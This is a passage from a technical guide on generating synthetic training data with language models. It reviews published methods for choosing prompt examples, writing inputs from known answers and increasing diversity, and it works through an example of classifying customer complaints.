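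In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) compared drawing examples at random with eight ways of choosing them, such as picking examples similar to one another or ones that a classifier found hard. They used seven datasets and three generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Starting from 20 real texts per class, each generator reworded texts or wrote new ones, and the researchers trained RoBERTa on the results. They repeated this with three draws of real texts for each dataset and generator, making 63 cases.

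On in-distribution test data, random choice was the best strategy in 20 of the 63 cases, more than any other, and zero-shot generation was never the best. On out-of-distribution data, such as restaurant reviews for a student trained on tweets, zero-shot generation was best in 10 cases and random choice in only 6. The strategy that was best most often, in 14 cases, first generates synthetic texts and then uses dissimilar ones as the examples. One possible reason is that real examples tie the generated text to their own source. The evidence for this is thin, because six of the ten cases where zero-shot generation was best came from a single dataset. The gains from careful selection were also generally small, so random choice is a sensible default.

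### Feedback from the student

A developer with no real examples can still put synthetic ones in the prompt. In each round of the ProGen method, the generator writes 1,000 examples, a student model trains on all the examples so far, and the method estimates which of them helped the student most. It keeps the best 50 and draws from them for the next round's prompts. After 100 rounds there are 100,000 examples.

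To find the helpful examples, ProGen estimates how the student's error on a validation set V would change if training gave an example z slightly more weight:

influence(z) = −∇L′(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training error and L′ the validation error. The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L′(V) describe how each error responds to small changes in the student's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the parameters would move. A negative influence means that more weight on z would reduce the validation error. The validation set is also synthetic and contains some wrong labels, so the method uses a form of L′ that tolerates them.

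Across five sentiment datasets, Ye and colleagues found that feedback raised DistilBERT's average accuracy from 82.9% to 86.5%. It also made the choice of prompt much less important, with the standard deviation across prompts falling from 5.0 points to 0.8. But the selection step doesn't deserve all the credit:

| Examples in the prompt | SST-2 | Electronics reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
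| None | 82.8 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| Random synthetic examples | 86.8 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Synthetic examples chosen by influence | 87.2 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| Real examples | 90.2 | 91.0 | 91.4 |

Random synthetic examples gave nearly the whole gain on SST-2, whereas on Yelp reviews the gain came almost entirely from selection. Real examples gave the best results throughout, but they came from the test set, so those results are an upper limit. Feedback slightly reduced diversity, so the researchers used it only half the time.

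The general idea also works with newer models. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four datasets of mathematical and logical problems with four small student models. With the same budget, generating data in response to the student's current state worked better than generating it all beforehand. Simple selection rules that needed little compute tended to work best.

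### Training a model on its own examples

The student and the generator can also be the same model. In the ZeroGen experiments, GPT-2 XL scored 80.6% on IMDb when prompted directly and 90.7% after fine-tuning on reviews it had written. Fine-tuning probably made the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried this with Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, using an instruction and up to three real examples per task. The model writes new inputs at a fairly high temperature, then answers them at a lower one with the real examples in the prompt. In classification tasks, it writes each input for a randomly chosen label, then labels the input again. Simple filters remove greetings, stray characters and texts whose length is more than two standard deviations from the mean of the real examples. The model then trains on what remains. The table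 gives averages over seven classification tasks and four writing tasks. ROUGE-L scores the writing by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

| Method | Classification (accuracy) | Writing (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with three real examples | 33.2 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the three real examples | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic inputs with random labels | 42.0 | – |
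| SELF-GUIDE | 47.7 | 59.4 |

Zhao and colleagues report gains over prompting of 14.5 points on classification tasks and 17.9 on writing tasks. Much of the classification gain comes from learning the answer format. On average, 45% of the original model's responses to these tasks contained no usable label, while after training every response contained one. Training with random labels gave 8.8 of the 14.5 points, and fine-tuning on three real examples came within 2.7 points of the full method. On two tasks the trained model scored about 33%, and its outputs are consistent with always giving the same one of three labels. The gain on writing tasks is more convincing because the method beat fine-tuning on the real examples by 6.5 points.

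### Growing a pool of instructions

All these methods start with a known task. Training a general assistant requires thousands of different tasks, which a model can also write. *Self-Instruct* uses GPT-3 to generate them, starting from 175 tasks that the researchers and their colleagues wrote.

1. The method draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompts the model to continue the list with new ones.
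2. It prompts the model to decide whether each new instruction describes a classification task.
3. The model writes an input and an output for the instruction. For classification tasks it starts with the label, because otherwise it tends to write inputs that mostly belong to one class.
4. Filters remove poor and repetitive items, and the remaining tasks join the pool for the next round.

The main filter accepts a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction in the pool is below 0.7. "Summarise this complaint in one sentence" and "Summarise this review in one sentence" share five of six words in the same order, so their similarity is 0.83 and the filter rejects the second. "Condense the customer's message into a single line" shares no words with the first and would pass, though the task is the same. Other rules discard instructions that mention images or graphs, which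 the model can't process, and identical inputs with conflicting outputs.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input–output pairs for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable output, and 54% were correct in every part.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. As with SELF-GUIDE, the starting score was very low partly because the original model's output rambled and did not stop where it should. A fairer comparison is with GPT-3 fine-tuned on a similar amount of data from existing human-labelled datasets, which scored 37.9. InstructGPT, OpenAI's own instruction-trained version, scored 40.8.

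In human ratings on 252 practical instructions, adding more data of the same quality brought little further improvement after 16,000 generated instructions. Replacing the outputs with ones from a stronger model improved the result by 10%, so wrong answers probably limited the student model more than a lack of tasks did. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) instead has the model reason step by step before it writes each new task.

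### Current practice and a prompt for the support team

*A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 59 biomedical studies published between 2020 and April 2025, 44 of which generated data mainly by prompting. The review counts 25 studies with detailed instructions, 17 with zero-shot prompts, 12 with few-shot prompts, 7 that added retrieved documents and 6 that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with some studies in several groups. Detailed instructions without examples are also zero-shot generation in the sense used here, so prompts without real examples seem to be the most common. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the review's list of studies marks 18 as few-shot rather than 12. The counts also don't show which style works best.

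The support team could start with a prompt like this one, filling in the braces for each class:

> You are a customer of a company that sells {products}. Write ten new complaints about {class}.
>
> {Class} means {definition}. It does not include {the class most easily confused with it}.
>
> These are real complaints of this kind: {up to five examples, drawn at random}
>
> Write in a similar style, but describe different problems. Do not copy or reword the examples. Put each complaint on a separate line.

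The safety definition might be "a product that has hurt someone or could do so", excluding messages from customers who mainly want a refund. The team should remove names and addresses from the real messages before using them in prompts. It can draw different examples for each billing prompt but would have to reuse the same two for safety, so it could leave them out of half the safety prompts, much as ProGen uses feedback only half of the time.

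A temperature between 0.7 and 1 is a reasonable first setting, and reading 50 complaints from each class will show whether they are too repetitive or often wrong. To choose between versions of the prompt, the team should train a student on the data from each and compare the students on a separate set of labelled real messages. Using the 200 test messages to choose would make the final score too high, as it was for ZeroGen.

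## Generating the input from a known answer

ZeroGen drew a class label, then generated a text to match it. The same order can help with much harder tasks, where the answer is a list of facts, a database query or a repaired program. In reverse task prompting, a developer chooses the answer first, then prompts the generator to write an input for it. The student trains on the pairs in the usual direction, from input to answer.

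This method can work even when the generator can't do the task itself. *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues, 2023) tested it on closed information extraction, which means finding every fact in a text that a fixed catalogue can express. The catalogue had 2.7 million entities, such as people and places, and 888 relations, such as "author" or "place of birth". To do the task directly, a model has to find every fact and match each name to the exact catalogue entry. GPT-3.5 often found the main facts but could not match them to the right entries. The reverse task only requires writing a sentence that states a few given facts. A model can do this without having learned the catalogue, and many different sentences would be correct. The catalogue also supplies facts that the generator may not have learned.

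### From a fact database to 1.8 million examples

The largest existing dataset for this task was REBEL, which automatically pairs Wikipedia text with facts from Wikidata, a public database. In many pairs, the text and facts don't match, and most of the dataset's relations are very rare. Josifoski and colleagues built a replacement in four steps.

1. They filtered Wikidata down to the entities and relations that occur in REBEL's training set. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object.
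2. They sampled sets of about three facts that could plausibly appear in the same text. The sampling follows links from one entity to the next and strongly favours entities already in the set, so most of the facts concern one or two entities.
3. After every 20,000 sets, they recalculated the sampling probabilities to favour the entities and relations that had come up least often. They also started new sets from these rare items, because a random walk seldom reaches them.
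4. They prompted a GPT-3.5 model for a text that states the facts in the set and no others.

This produced 1.8 million training examples. The median relation occurs 1,380 times in the new data, compared with 34 times in REBEL. The training texts were generated with code-davinci-002, which was free to use at the time. A better model, text-davinci-003, generated about 60,000 validation and test examples for $224. At that price, the training set would have cost about $6,700.

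### How well the text matches the facts

For example, a generator given three facts about the film *Jaws* might write "Jaws, directed by Steven Spielberg with music by John Williams, stars Roy Scheider."

| Fact | Given to the generator | Stated in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaws, director, Steven Spielberg | Yes | Yes |
| Jaws, composer, John Williams | Yes | Yes |
| Jaws, country of origin, United States | Yes | No |
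| Jaws, cast member, Roy Scheider | No | Yes |

Precision here is the share of facts in the generated sentence that the generator was given, and recall is the share of given facts that appear in the sentence. Both are 2/3, so F1 is also 2/3. The sentence omits the country of origin, which is in the answer, so training on this pair teaches the student to invent facts. It also mentions Roy Scheider, who is not in the answer, and this teaches the student to leave facts out.

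Josifoski and colleagues measured these errors by having both models write a text for each of 50 fact sets from REBEL. People then compared the facts with the new texts and with REBEL's original texts.

| Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL's original text | 29.4% | 56.1% |
| code-davinci-002, which wrote the training set | 57.4% | 70.4% |
| text-davinci-003, which wrote the test set | 84.8% | 78.5% |

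The best figures apply only to the model that generated the test set. In the training data, over 40% of the facts in a typical text may be missing from its answer, though the precision estimate is uncertain by about 10 points either way because it is based on so few texts. In one case, code-davinci-002 received only the fact that the Cleveland Cavaliers play in the National Basketball Association, and added their city, conference and division.

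### A large gain on generated text and a loss on real text

The student models, called SynthIE, are versions of the language model Flan-T5 with 220 million and 770 million parameters. For comparison, the researchers also trained the smaller version on REBEL. The table gives micro-F1, which pools all facts so that common relations dominate, and macro-F1, which here averages F1 over relations.

| Student | Generated test set: micro / macro | Hand-annotated real text: micro / macro |
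|---|---|---|
| 220 million, trained on REBEL | 34.6 / 13.9 | 62.2 / 33.3 |
| 220 million, trained on synthetic data | 91.4 / 93.1 | 48.1 / 33.1 |
| 770 million, trained on synthetic data | 93.0 / 95.0 | 61.3 / 51.0 |

On the generated test set, synthetic training data raised the smaller student's micro-F1 by 57 points and its macro-F1 by 79. On 360 real, hand-annotated passages from REBEL, the same student scored 14 points lower in micro-F1 and about the same in macro-F1. The larger student did much better in macro-F1, but without a student of that size trained on REBEL, we can't tell how much of this is due to the data.

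Both tests are biased. The generated test set favours the student trained on synthetic data, because its fact sets were sampled in the same way as that training data and its text came from a closely related model. The real passages come from the same source as REBEL's training text, which helps the student trained on REBEL. However, the annotators chose from a list of candidate facts that came from REBEL's labels and the larger SynthIE model's own predictions, so a correct fact that only the REBEL student found would count as an error.

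Josifoski and colleagues suggest that the students trained on synthetic data do poorly on real text because it contains information that the catalogue can't express, such as "He plays the guitar" when nothing identifies the person. These students learned from text in which nearly everything was supposed to have a catalogue entry, so they try to express such information anyway. The real passages are the more relevant test for actual use, and they provide no evidence that students of the same size did better overall with the synthetic data than with the noisy dataset it replaced.

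A later experiment on real text gave clearer evidence against reverse prompting. In *Exploring LLM-based Data Synthesis Strategies for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to find events, such as frying or removing something, in Japanese conversations about cooking. They generated 4,300 conversations by writing the text first and labelling it afterwards, and another 4,300 by choosing the labels first. On real conversations, the model trained on the text-first data reached an F1 of 0.538 for detecting events, compared with 0.389 for the model trained on the label-first data. Training on 51 human-labelled conversations gave 0.398.

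The label-first texts were too uniform. For the label "remove", a single Japanese verb made up more than half of the mentions, compared with less than 5% in real conversations. The verb was one of several examples in the instructions, and the generator kept using it even though the sample conversations in the prompt used others. Generated text therefore needs to sound like real text as well as match its label. GPT-4 could also do the task directly fairly well, scoring 0.526 with three examples, so there was less to gain from reversing the task.

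### Questions for queries and bug reports for fixes

Database queries suit the method well. In *OmniSQL*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) created training data for turning ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A language model invents a database from a table found on the web, writes a query at one of four difficulty levels, and then writes a question that the query answers, in one of nine styles. Finally, it writes the reasoning that leads from the question to the query. The researchers argue that describing a query is easier than writing one, because a question can be phrased in many ways, while a query generated for a question may well be wrong.

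The process produced 2.5 million examples over more than 16,000 invented databases. On average across nine existing test datasets, student models with 7 to 32 billion parameters matched or outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o. This is better evidence than SynthIE's gains on its own generated test set. However, the generated reasoning may also have contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing the query first.

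Sometimes the queries already exist. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a tool for generating data, describes how the security company CrowdStrike used the tool to write plain-language descriptions of its analysts' queries, after removing sensitive values. The answers in this data are therefore queries that people needed.

Software repair problems can also be generated this way. The known answer is a fix that passes its tests, and the generator writes the problem as a bug report. Developers' own descriptions of a fix are often unsuitable because, as *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) points out, they are usually written after the repair and may reveal it. *R2E-Gym* (2025) therefore prompts the generator to describe the failing test and the expected behaviour without giving away the solution. *SWE-Next* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that generated bug reports can be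 about as useful for training as real ones.

### Instructions for existing text

The answer can also be a text that somebody has already written. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) named their method after back-translation, which also generates only the input. They started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses. They trained one copy of the language model LLaMA on these pairs to write the instruction for a given response, and another to respond to instructions. The first model then wrote instructions for 502,133 passages of web text. The second model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and after a second round of scoring with an improved model, the researchers kept the best 41,821 pairs, about 8%.

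They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these pairs together with the original ones. With GPT-4 as judge, its responses beat those of text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of cases, compared with 71.8% for a LLaMA of the same size trained on about 9,000 human-annotated examples. Adding unselected pairs brought no improvement, however many there were. The selected pairs did no better than the human-written ones when used alone, so the gain came from combining the two.

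One problem is that web pages aren't written as responses to anyone, and they contain asides, introductions and advertising. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, tried to fix this by choosing the text more carefully and rewriting it. They used simple rules to pick out passages that look like practical guidance, such as those with several paragraphs that begin with an imperative. One model then wrote an instruction for each passage, and another rewrote the passage as a direct response. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat text-davinci-003 after training on different data.

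| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 human-written pairs | 61.7% |
| The same, plus 8,000 pairs from the full method | 63.8% |
| The same, plus 8,000 pairs from randomly chosen web text | 61.4% |
| The same, plus 8,000 pairs without rewriting | 49.2% |
| The same, plus 8,000 pairs rewritten by a model trained only on the human-written pairs | 56.6% |
| The same, plus 32,000 pairs from the full method | 65.4% |

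Rewriting made the largest difference, but only with a good rewriter. That rewriter was trained on 4,000 examples from ChatGPT, so part of the gain may come from ChatGPT's writing. The gain is also small. With 805 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 2.1-point improvement from 8,000 pairs could easily be noise.

The two studies also disagree. When Chen and colleagues reimplemented instruction backtranslation with 32,000 pairs, the win rate fell to 49.2%, well below the rate for the human-written pairs alone. They used a different collection of web text, which may explain some of the difference.

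More recent prompts are more detailed. The *HSS-Synth* (2026) prompt, for humanities and social science writing, requires the instruction to specify the main argument, supporting points, structure, narrative voice and length. It also forbids mentioning a source text, since a real user wouldn't have one. *SearchArt* (2026) treats expert surveys and reports as answers and infers the research question behind each, to train models that write long reports from web searches.

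### Questions from passages

A generator can also write questions that a passage answers. ZeroGen did this for SQuAD, but the model trained on its questions performed much worse than one trained on human data. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied a similar idea to pretraining, using templates from real users to make the questions more realistic.

One method turns about 18 million real queries into templates, such as "Compare and contrast" followed by two blanks. A search model matches the templates to web documents, and a small language model fills in the blanks and extracts an answer. At least 80% of each answer has to come directly from the document, which limits how much the small model can invent. More than a billion query-answer pairs remain after a judge model removes the poor ones.

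The test of the data used models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 300 billion tokens derived from the same collection of web text. MixEval mainly tests knowledge, and MT-Bench-101 gives responses to realistic requests a score out of 10.

| Pretraining data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 24.0% | 3.5 |
| Questions and answers from Nemotron-CC | 27.1% | 3.4 |
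| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 |

Ordinary question generation, as in Nemotron-CC, modestly improved knowledge but did not improve performance on realistic requests. On a third test, a judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the one trained on web text 64% of the time, and to the one trained on ordinary questions and answers 76% of the time. Patel and colleagues attribute their better results mainly to the variety of real users' queries. They note that many questions generated in earlier work make sense only alongside the source passage, such as "What club does Helen like?"

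All three tests use instructions and questions, which favours training data in that form. The researchers concede that ordinary pretraining probably produces a model better at predicting ordinary text.

### Inputs that give the answer away

When the generator is given the answer, it may include clues that a real input would not contain. A message generated as a safety complaint may use the words "safety hazard", while a real customer just writes that the charger melted. The student can then learn to rely on those words. The support team can reduce this risk by telling the generator not to name the class.

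Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, studied a similar problem in training questions for search agents, which are models that answer by running many web searches. Their method picks an obscure entity, collects related facts from several sources, and writes a question whose clues together lead to one answer. A question with many clues can still be easy. One clue may identify the answer by itself, or a single page may confirm several clues. The question may also contain an exact name or number that can be searched directly, and sometimes the agent can answer without searching.

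To prevent this, the method leaves out names and makes exact values vaguer, so that 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". It then has a strong agent attempt each question and revises those that are too easy. Vague questions can have several correct answers, though. People judged that 72% of the drafts the agent initially failed to solve had a unique answer, and this rose to 90% after repair.

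Training raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 62.9% to 83.3%. But the agent trained on search records from a stronger model, so much of the gain may come from copying how that model searches. A more informative comparison used 3,000 records from the same stronger model for each set of questions, with the same average number of searches. Training on the new questions gave a score of 63.9%, compared with 60.7% for other public datasets. In another experiment, removing several of the safeguards against giveaways lowered the score from 61.9% to 54.9%. Preventing giveaways therefore probably adds a few points, much less than the full 20.4-point gain.

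### Answers that are unlike real ones

Choosing the answers also means choosing how common each one is, and some may be missing. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reverse synthesis as one of three main ways to create tasks for agents. In this method, an agent explores an environment, and a model then writes a task that fits what happened. *LOGIGEN* (2026) points out that this kind of data usually comes from successful runs, so it contains few cases in which a rule blocks an action and the agent has to ask for clarification or find another way.

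A simple correction is possible if every kind of answer is present but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the team trains a student on 500 safety complaints and 500 others, but only 5% of real complaints are about safety. A certain wording appears in 18% of safety complaints and 2% of the others.

| | Safety complaints with this wording | Other complaints with this wording | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
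| Training set of 1,000 | 90 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 real complaints | 9 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 0.32 |

The student learns to give such a message a 0.9 probability of being about safety. That is right for the training set, but among real complaints the correct figure is 0.32. The general correction follows from Bayes' rule. For each class y, let r(y) be its real share divided by its share of the training data. Then

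p_real(y | x) = p_student(y | x) r(y) / Σₖ p_student(k | x) r(k)

Here r is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for safety and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the rest, which gives

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.9) = 0.09/0.28 ≈ 0.32

The correction needs no retraining and works for any number of classes. It assumes that the student's probabilities are accurate for its training data and that the generated complaints in each class resemble the real ones. If generated safety complaints mention fires far more often than real ones do, adjusting the class shares won't help.

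The team also needs to know the real shares, and should label a few hundred randomly chosen messages to estimate them. Two safety complaints among 30 messages is about 7%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. A corrected probability of 0.32 may still be high enough to have a person review the message, because missing a dangerous product is much worse than checking a harmless complaint.

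## Getting varied examples

If a developer sends the same prompt thousands of times, many of the resulting texts will be similar. The support team wants 1,000 safety complaints, but it will gain little if 800 of them are about an overheating battery.

### Why one prompt gives similar texts

Part of the reason is sampling itself, since a generator picks likely text more often than unlikely text. Preference training, which uses people's judgments about which responses are better, usually makes this worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

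r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model was used to measure typicality.

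Preference training normally maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Among equally useful responses, the ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. As a simplified example, suppose there are only five possible safety complaints, all equally useful, and γ is 2:

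| Complaint | Probability before | Probability after | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery overheats | 0.60 | 0.829 | 829 |
| Sharp edge cuts hand | 0.25 | 0.144 | 144 |
| Fumes cause headache | 0.10 | 0.023 | 23 |
| Small part comes loose near a baby | 0.04 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Child lock fails | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

The team could expect ten complaints about child locks from the model before preference training, but afterwards there is a 79% chance of getting none. A student model trained on the resulting set sees the battery complaint hundreds of times, long after it has stopped learning anything from it. If the set has no complaints about child locks, the student has no examples from which to learn how to handle them.

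Supervised fine-tuning and chat formatting can also reduce diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after preference training, so most of the loss came before preference training. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that the fixed markers chat models use to separate messages also narrow the output, even at high temperatures. But fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), whether a model's output is more or less varied than the data it should imitate depends on the model and dataset.

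The remaining cause of repetition is that each call to the generator has no record of what earlier calls produced. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-5 mini write five exam questions per call for 200 calls. In the last 50 calls, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was much lower for creative writing prompts (8.4%) and packaging ideas (4%).

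### Measuring diversity

Self-BLEU, described earlier, counts word sequences that texts share. A simpler measure is distinct-n, the number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of such sequences. "The charger melted" and "The charger exploded" contain four two-word sequences, of which three are different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. The score tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so scores are comparable only between datasets of similar size.

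Word counts do not detect when two texts say the same thing in different words. To compare meaning, a developer can use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. A common diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts.

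The average can hide a lot of repetition. Take ten unrelated texts and copy each 100 times. Only about a tenth of the pairs are copies of each other, so the score is 0.90, although the set contains just ten texts. The Vendi score deals with this by estimating how many really different texts a set contains. Let K be the table of similarities between n texts, with 1 for each text compared with itself, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. These add up to 1 and show how the variation is divided among independent directions. Then

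Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

with zero eigenvalues contributing nothing.

| Four texts | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated pairs of identical texts | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

The set of copied texts scores 10. If the five safety complaints above are unrelated to one another, preference training lowers the Vendi score of a large sample from about 2.9 to 1.7.

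Different measures of diversity can lead to different conclusions about the same data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, embedding distance was nearly the same for human answers (0.97) and generated ones (0.95), but the vocabulary of the human answers grew much faster as more text was added. The direction of a score also needs checking, since two of the studies below report a measure called inter-sample n-gram frequency, and one treats high values as diverse while the other treats low values as diverse.

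### Varying topic, length and style

The most direct way to get varied examples is to change the prompt each time. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version of this called AttrPrompt. The researchers asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a kind of text, kept the best suggestions, and had ChatGPT list possible values for each. For newspaper articles, the attributes were subtopic, location, style and length, which gave 600 combinations per class. Each prompt used a random combination.

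Some values fit more than one class. For example, the effect of tariffs on manufacturers was suggested as a subtopic for "economy" but could equally belong to "international business". ChatGPT therefore checked each class's values against the five classes most similar to it, and the method dropped any values that overlapped. The table shows the accuracy of BERT when trained on datasets of equal size, and of ChatGPT when it labelled the test texts directly.

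| Dataset (classes) | Simple prompt | AttrPrompt | Real data | ChatGPT directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles (26) | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews (23) | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 59.6 |
| Reddit posts (45) | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| StackExchange questions (50) | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 | 44.7 |

AttrPrompt's data matched or beat the full simple-prompt dataset on all four tasks at 5% of the query cost. For the newspaper task, that means a few hundred articles did as well as 9,000. Raising the temperature with the simple prompt helped little.

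Variety seems to matter more here than the quality of any one attribute value. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute and varied the rest, the student usually got worse. When they fixed every attribute at the value that had worked best on its own, the student did much worse than with random combinations. They also found that adding AttrPrompt to three methods designed to cope with wrong labels, including ProGen, raised accuracy by 3.9 to 9.6 points, which suggests that repetition limited these students more than label errors did.

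The same study found a strong regional bias in the simple-prompt news articles. A classifier placed 68% of them in North America and 0.69% in Africa. AttrPrompt spread locations almost evenly, which was less realistic because real New York Times articles are also mostly about North America. The bias was also hard to predict across classes. Among tennis articles, the simple prompt favoured Oceania over North America, while real ones favoured North America. A developer who uses attributes should therefore decide for each one whether to match its real distribution or cover rare values more fully.

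### Real documents as seeds

Attribute lists are short, and those written by the generator probably have the same gaps as its other output. Real documents supply details that nobody has to list. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) started with 50 or 100 real examples per class and used each as a search query in a large collection of news articles or product descriptions. It kept documents with a cosine similarity to the query between 0.4 and 0.9, which excluded irrelevant texts and likely copies. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, then turned each document into an example with the query's label, so a product description might become an unhappy review.

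The reviews became much more specific. In 8,000 product reviews, few-shot prompting mentioned 480 different organisations, generation from retrieved documents mentioned 2,718, and real reviews mentioned 3,943. The effect on student models was less dramatic:

| Training data | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 65.3 |
| Retrieved documents, no examples in the prompt | 77.3 |
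| Few-shot prompting, 32 examples | 80.1 |
| Retrieved documents, 3 examples | 81.4 |
| The real seed examples alone | 80.3 |
| Full real training set | 89.4 |

The 12-point gain in the zero-shot case is partly due to real examples, which the method used as search queries. With examples in the prompt, retrieval added only 1.3 points, and the resulting student beat one trained directly on the seeds by about one point on average. The synthetic data beat the seeds by 5 points on humorous questions about products but was 4 points worse on biased political news.

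Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT Your Dataset*, searched 383 million web documents for ones similar to a small set of human-written examples, as few as eight. Half of the retrieved documents were close to an individual example and half to the average of all the examples, to balance specific matches against the general subject. Mistral 7B turned the documents into questions and answers or summaries. A student model's accuracy on biology questions rose from 65.7% with only the human-written examples to 80.4% as the dataset grew to 25,000 items. A student trained on 1,192 human-made questions scored 92.7% on the same test, which came from the same source as its training data. On four other biology tests, the student trained on synthetic data scored slightly higher, 66.5% against 65.8%, but the difference is too small to show which generalises better.

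On a fifth task, writing recipes, the student model got worse as the dataset grew. Larger datasets drew on documents further down the search ranking, which Ziegler and colleagues found were less relevant. A judge model preferred the dataset's recipes to those of a standard chat model about 40% of the time in the smaller sets but only 30% in the largest.

### Personas

Another popular method is to have the generator write as different people, such as a retired nurse or a student in a shared flat. These descriptions, called personas, make it easy to produce thousands of different prompts, but different prompts may still lead to similar texts.

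In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 characteristics, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire with five possible answers per question. To measure variety, they calculated the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the share choosing each answer. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all answers are equally common. Real people averaged 3.69, and seven models scored lower, between 1.36 and 3.58. The lowest-scoring model chose the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. The eighth model gave varied answers, but most fell outside the range of real people's responses.

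Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gap. Extra training for role-play worsened some measures. It reduced the share of the human range covered by one 32-billion-parameter model's answers from 64% to 38%. However, the same model can be narrow on one task and varied on another, and the study did not train any student models on the output. The results are a good reason to check what personas produce, but they don't show that personas are useless for writing complaints.

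Asking for "diverse personas" mostly produced clusters of stereotypes in *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind. In the study's alternative method, a program first places each person on scales relevant to the subject, such as budget and diet for a food delivery app, and a language model then writes a full description to fit. Paglieri and colleagues improved the program automatically over 500 rounds, and on new subjects it beat all four alternatives on six measures of diversity. The method is similar to AttrPrompt, but the attributes describe the writer instead of the text.

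### Several examples in one call

A model can avoid repeating itself if the texts it has already generated are still in its context. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this on software requirements, which are short statements of what a program must do. They had GPT-4.1 nano write 500 examples per class, either one or 20 per call, and trained BERT on the results. Writing 20 per call also requires only a twentieth as many calls.

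| Task | F1, one per call | F1, 20 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related or not | 0.325 | 0.763 |
| About quality or not | 0.430 | 0.590 |
| Type of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 |
| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 |

F1 here is an average weighted by class size. The gains are large, but the starting scores are very low. On the last task, both students scored below the roughly 0.47 that always answering "functional" would get.

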